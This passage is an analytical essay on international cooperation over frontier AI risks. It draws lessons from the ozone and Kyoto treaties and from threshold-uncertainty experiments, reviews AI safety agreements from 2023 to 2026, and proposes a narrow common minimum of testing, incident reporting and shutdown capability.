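Selective precaution also favours narrow agreements on single risks. Suppose four governments negotiate over six risks, and each government has an 80 percent chance of accepting a rule on any one of them. If these decisions are independent, all four governments accept a given rule 41 percent of the time. A package of all six rules would pass about once in 200 attempts, but six separate negotiations would produce at least one agreement 96 percent of the time.

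This calculation leaves out that packages let governments trade concessions on different issues. China might accept inspections in return for chips, but it can't make that deal if the talks cover only inspections. Narrow agreements therefore suit risks on which each government would gain from a rule that the others also follow. A government that would lose from the rule needs a concession on another issue.

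### Why the ozone treaty worked and Kyoto struggled

The 1987 Montreal Protocol cut the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other gases that destroy the ozone layer. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol was meant to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that their different outcomes depended largely on the domestic costs and benefits that American officials expected from each treaty.

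| Estimated effect on the United States, in billions of dollars | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
| The same ozone cuts by the United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| The same climate cuts by the United States alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The ozone figures are Environmental Protection Agency figures from the time, in 1985 dollars. Sunstein compiled the climate figures, in 1990 dollars, from work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. He treats both sets as evidence of what officials believed and doesn't endorse either.

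On ozone, the United States was in the opposite position to Country A, because the rule was worth adopting even if no other country did. But acting alone would mostly have delayed the loss of ozone. The agency expected the ozone layer to shrink by 50 percent by 2100 without controls, 49 percent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 percent under the treaty. American rules on frontier models could have the same weakness, because they would cover most of the danger while American developers lead, but much less if developers elsewhere catch up.

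Science and commercial interests both contributed to the agreement in Montreal. In 1985 researchers reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 percent since 1957. Reagan's advisers disagreed about how strict the controls should be until his Council of Economic Advisers found that the benefit of preventing skin cancer deaths would far exceed the cost of the controls. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had made progress on substitutes, and in 1986 it dropped its opposition to international limits. It wanted as many countries as possible to join so that production would not move to those that stayed out.

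European governments could read the same studies as the Americans, but they had more to lose and resisted longer. Britain was protecting Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest producers. European negotiators asked for a freeze, the Americans wanted a 95 percent cut, and the final treaty required 50 percent. Britain and the company dropped their opposition later, once the company saw a market for its own substitutes.

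The treaty also used both remedies for differing interests. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply and a fund that began with $400 million. Countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions. By the time Sunstein wrote, 183 countries had ratified the treaty and global emissions of the gases had fallen by more than 95 percent.

The Kyoto Protocol had no trade penalties and set no limits for China or India. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that bound the United States but not developing countries. The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway but never submitted it for ratification. Some governments that did ratify it had promised little. Russia, for example, agreed to keep its emissions at their 1990 level when economic collapse had already cut them to 70 percent of that level.

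If these estimates were right, paying the United States to join would not have saved Kyoto, because the countries that gained could not have compensated those that lost. The estimated worldwide benefits were $96 billion and the costs were $338 billion, or $217 billion after counting the money Eastern Europe would earn from selling emission permits. The benefits were small because the treaty left out the fastest-growing emitters, and Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. A weak agreement can therefore be harder for countries to accept than a strong one, if it imposes high costs on some of them and barely reduces the danger.

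The estimates are open to dispute, especially for climate, where different assumptions about future generations or abrupt warming can multiply the benefits. In a reply to a shorter version of the article (Sunstein 2008), the environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw (2008) questioned whether cost-benefit analysis was reliable enough for the purpose. He also objected that far more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and that dealing with it takes a much wider range of measures. A climate treaty has to change nearly all industries, rather than the few that a treaty on CFCs had to change.

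Frontier AI resembles CFCs in that a few companies build the most capable models, but it is more like fossil fuels in that nothing can easily replace it. DuPont could sell a different coolant, but a developer that holds back a dangerous model has no equally profitable product to sell instead. AI is closer to the ozone case if developers can make their models safe at a modest cost, and closer to the climate case if safety requires them to stop building more capable models for years.

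### A disaster at an unknown distance

In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the economist Scott Barrett showed that fear of a shared catastrophe can be enough to make countries cooperate if avoiding the catastrophe is worth much more than it costs and everyone knows where the danger begins. Each country then does its share because it knows that the catastrophe will follow if it doesn't.

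Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in Germany, who played in groups of ten for real money. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

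In other versions of the game, the loss was uncertain (€10 to €20), the threshold was uncertain (100 to 200 chips), or both were. The computer chose the unknown amounts at random after everyone had contributed.

| What players did not know | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups sure to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
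| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not hurt cooperation, but cooperation collapsed when players were unsure of the threshold for triggering it, even though those players promised more than the others. In 16 of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, disaster was certain, and in the other four it had at least an 80 percent chance.

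The reason is in the value of one more chip. With a known threshold of 150, a player who expects the other nine to buy 15 each knows that the group needs 15 more. The last five cost €5 and prevent a loss of €15. When the threshold could be anywhere in a range of R chips, one more chip within that range has only a 1-in-R chance of making the difference, so its value to the buyer in euros is

0.05 + 15/R

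For the range from 100 to 200, an expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and is worth €0.20 to each of the ten players, or €2 altogether. Every player is now in Country A's position, where buying helps the group but leaves the buyer worse off.

An expensive chip returns more than it costs only if R is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges above and below that value.

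| Possible threshold | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation weakened at a range of 10 and failed at 20, as the formula predicts. The results in the top and bottom rows match those of the 2012 study and seem to come from the same games, so the later study probably adds 300 new players rather than 500.

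Nobody can locate the threshold for losing control of an AI system nearly this precisely. Research that narrows the range would help, but halving a very wide range may not change what any government does. More detail about how bad a disaster would be is unlikely to help if governments already believe it would be terrible.

The formula also shows that the tolerable range grows with the size of the loss, which is more hopeful. If the players had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, it would have been in each player's interest to buy enough chips to be safe, as long as the others did the same, even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. An AI catastrophe could be enormous compared with the cost of testing models, so governments might cooperate despite great uncertainty about where the danger begins. But they would have to believe in the danger, and no experiment can put students through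 a loss of that kind.

Governments also differ from students in an experiment, who meet once and have equal roles. Governments have unequal roles, and they can watch each other for years and retaliate. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews later experiments and reports that people cooperate more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is none.

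Barrett and Dannenberg suggest two ways for a treaty to succeed when fear of the threshold is not enough. It can restrict trade with countries that stay out, as the Montreal Protocol did, or set a technical standard that becomes more valuable as more countries adopt it, as with oil tanker rules. For AI, the standard could be a safety test that every member accepts. A developer could then test a model once and sell it in every member country, so each new member would give developers another reason to have their models tested.

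### What governments have agreed since 2023

| Date | Step | Who agreed | What they agreed | Obstacle it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | AI could cause catastrophic harm; support for a shared scientific report | Differing assessments |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit | 16 companies; separately, 27 countries and the EU, without China | Companies would publish safety frameworks; governments would work on shared risk thresholds | Uncertain thresholds |
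| November 2024 | Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU, without China | Joint work on testing | Differing assessments |
| November 2024 | Meeting of Presidents Biden and Xi | United States and China | Humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Rivalry, on one risk |
| February 2025 | Paris summit | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Unequal benefits |
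| August 2025 | UN scientific panel and dialogue | UN General Assembly | Regular scientific reports and a yearly meeting of governments | Differing assessments |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit | More than 80 governments and organisations, including the United States and China | Wider access to AI, through voluntary steps | Unequal benefits |
| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission, without the United States or China | Mandatory testing; exploring a body that could verify compliance | Distrust between states |
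| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies at first | Shared evaluation methods, incident alerts and shutdown mechanisms | Differing assessments; slow warnings |
| 23 November 2026 | Request by the UN secretary-general | Nobody yet | A global framework within a year | Distrust between states |

Much of this effort has gone into building a common view of the risks. The Bletchley summit led to the international report by Bengio and colleagues, and the UN panel of 40 scientists has a similar task with a wider membership. Its mandate excludes military AI and policy prescriptions. The General Assembly created the panel by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control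 of AI.

Official assessors already agree fairly well about the gravest risks, so disagreement about risk is a smaller obstacle than countries' political and economic incentives. Further scientific work is still useful because inspectors will need reliable tests to verify compliance. But none of the steps in the table would reward a country for adopting a safety rule or penalise one that refuses.

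The United States and China have agreed on one narrow point. Their officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no result. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The issue suits a narrow agreement because neither country gains from letting software start a nuclear war, so neither had to give up anything it wanted. However, neither government accepted a way to verify the promise.

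The September 2026 call goes further on paper, asking for mandatory testing before release and for evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross agreed thresholds. Such thresholds could partly make up for not knowing where the real danger begins. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists signatories from 20 countries, including two from Finland. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing.

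Most of the countries that signed host no leading developer. Like Country B, they can support strict rules with little to lose because the burden would fall on others. Their support shows demand for an agreement but does little to bring in the countries that would lose a lot by agreeing.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the discussion. The first governments to sign were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, but omits one company, Sakana AI. The additional countries may have signed later, since the call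 remains open (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*).

The developers among the signatories promised mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The signatories will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and governments will offer safe channels for whistleblowers. The signatories set no common limit on risk, so a company can keep every promise and still release a model that another signatory would consider too dangerous.

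The call could develop into a stronger agreement. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents it as building on earlier steps, including the Seoul commitments. The Montreal Protocol also became stricter when its members agreed in 1990 to replace the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out of several CFCs. But climate diplomacy also began with a broad convention, adopted in 1992 without binding targets, and the United States refused to join the protocol that followed. The Montreal Protocol tightened quickly because substitutes had made the cuts cheap.

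António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has asked countries to agree within a year on a global AI framework backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Independent oversight would address distrust between states, but Guterres can't compel any state to accept it. Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, also wants to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so it is a better place than the Paris Call for bargaining over interests.

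### What a bargain would need

Cash payments make less sense for AI than for ozone. Rich countries paid poorer ones through the Montreal Protocol's fund, but an AI fund would have to pay the United States and China, the world's two largest economies. Concessions such as access to markets, chips or data centres are more plausible.

Countries could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions by joining the treaty. US restrictions on China's access to advanced chips give China no similar reason to adopt an AI safety rule, since doing so would not lift them. The EU's AI Act is closer to the Montreal model, because a foreign developer can keep its European customers by meeting the Act's requirements. However, the Act applies to companies and does not require their governments to do anything.

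Washington and Beijing would each want proof that the other was complying. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can limit frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The strongest reason for optimism is that training the largest models takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, both of which are hard to hide. Verification gets harder if developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips, or if they use a powerful model internally without releasing it. Inspectors would also have to see enough to detect cheating without learning commercial or military secrets.

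The developers themselves may be making an agreement easier to reach. In July 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulation. *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three supported independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role. On the same day in early December, the three companies called for strict limits, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

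DuPont's decision in 1986 to support worldwide limits on CFCs is the obvious precedent. When the companies that would pay for a rule ask for it, a government that gives their profits extra weight has less reason to refuse. But DuPont wanted worldwide limits partly because it expected to sell the substitutes, whereas AI developers would want them partly because national limits would help their foreign competitors. A US-led body would not solve that problem unless China joined, and China has little reason to let an American institution judge its models.

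### Do they mean the same thing by "safety"?

Governments cannot agree on AI safety if they mean different things by "safety". Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, claim that the EU, the United States and China do mean different things by it. They conclude that the shared vocabulary hides a disagreement about what is being governed, and that technical adjustments alone cannot align the three systems.

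Guo and Zhang used a program to find which terms in official policy texts from 2023 to 2025 appeared within the same 15-word window more often than their frequency would predict. In the European texts, "safety" was most closely associated with "health". In the American texts it was associated with "robustness" and "reliability", and in the Chinese ones *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was associated with "stability". Guo and Zhang infer that Europe treats AI as a product to certify, America as a system to optimise and China as infrastructure to keep stable.

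The evidence is uneven. "Health" appears in 975 of the European windows, so that link rests on many passages. "Robustness" appears in only 15 American windows. Because each 15-word window starts one word after the last, a single mention appears in 15 windows, so the American finding on robustness apparently rests on one mention. "Reliability" also appears in 15 windows. The American texts include the 2023 executive order, which has been revoked. The Chinese result depends partly on a word that covers two English words.

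More fundamentally, the words that appear together in a law do not show what officials can agree on. Official bodies in Europe and China name the same gravest dangers, even if they also mean other things by safety. If a model gave a novice working instructions for making a pathogen, officials in Brussels, Washington and Beijing would all recognise the danger. Guo and Zhang also go too far in suggesting that rivalry cannot explain the differences in their rules because the three powers are not competing over the same thing. The United States and China are competing over the same chips and many of the same AI abilities.

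The argument is more convincing against a broad treaty on "AI safety" than against a narrow one. China could sign a broad treaty and count its controls on political content as compliance, while the United States could count voluntary tests of reliability. An agreement that specified a dangerous ability, the test for it and what a developer must do after a bad result would make it much harder for countries to count such different measures as compliance.

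### A common minimum for a few countries

Most AI rules do not need to be the same everywhere. If Illinois bans discriminatory hiring software and Texas allows it, Texans bear most of the consequences. Countries can weigh privacy against policing differently and learn from each other's mistakes. If every country had copied the EU's high-risk duties in 2024, all of them might have been waiting for the same missing standards in 2026.

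Different tests can also catch different dangers. Suppose two countries each test a model before allowing its release, and each test misses 20 percent of dangerous models. If they use the same test, both miss the same models, and 20 percent still get through. If the tests are independent and failing either one stops the release, only 4 percent get through.

Diversity in national rules stops being useful when one country's weak rules endanger everyone else. Suppose two countries host all the frontier developers. One has strict rules and a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a global disaster, while the other has lax rules and a 10 percent chance. The world's yearly risk is about 11 percent. Eliminating the strict country's risk would lower the total only to 10 percent, while halving the lax country's risk would lower it to about 6 percent. The strict country may therefore gain more from helping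 or pressuring the lax one than from tightening its own rules.

A common minimum could address catastrophic risks without making all AI rules uniform. It might require developers to test a model for a few abilities that could lead to catastrophe before they release it or use it widely inside the company. They might also have to protect the model from theft, report serious incidents and be able to shut the model down. Each country could choose its own laws and regulators, and could set stricter requirements.

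Few countries would have to join at first. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers, and adding the EU, Britain and Canada would cover nearly all the rest. Small groups have sometimes made it easier for larger ones to form. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, note a common view that the United States and China used their joint announcement on emissions to encourage others in the global climate talks.

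The other countries would still have reasons to object. They would share the danger without a vote on how much of it to accept, and the two powers might set a minimum standard that suited their own developers. That minimum could also become a maximum if companies used it to argue that stricter national rules were unnecessary, as they have argued for a US federal law that would override state laws. Countries outside the group have some leverage because developers want their customers, and these countries could admit only models that had passed the agreed tests.

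That leverage does not work on models that anyone can download. A company can release one from a country outside the agreement, and border controls cannot keep it out or recall it. The minimum would have to cover each new country whose developers reached the dangerous level, so the group could stay small only while frontier models remained hard to build.
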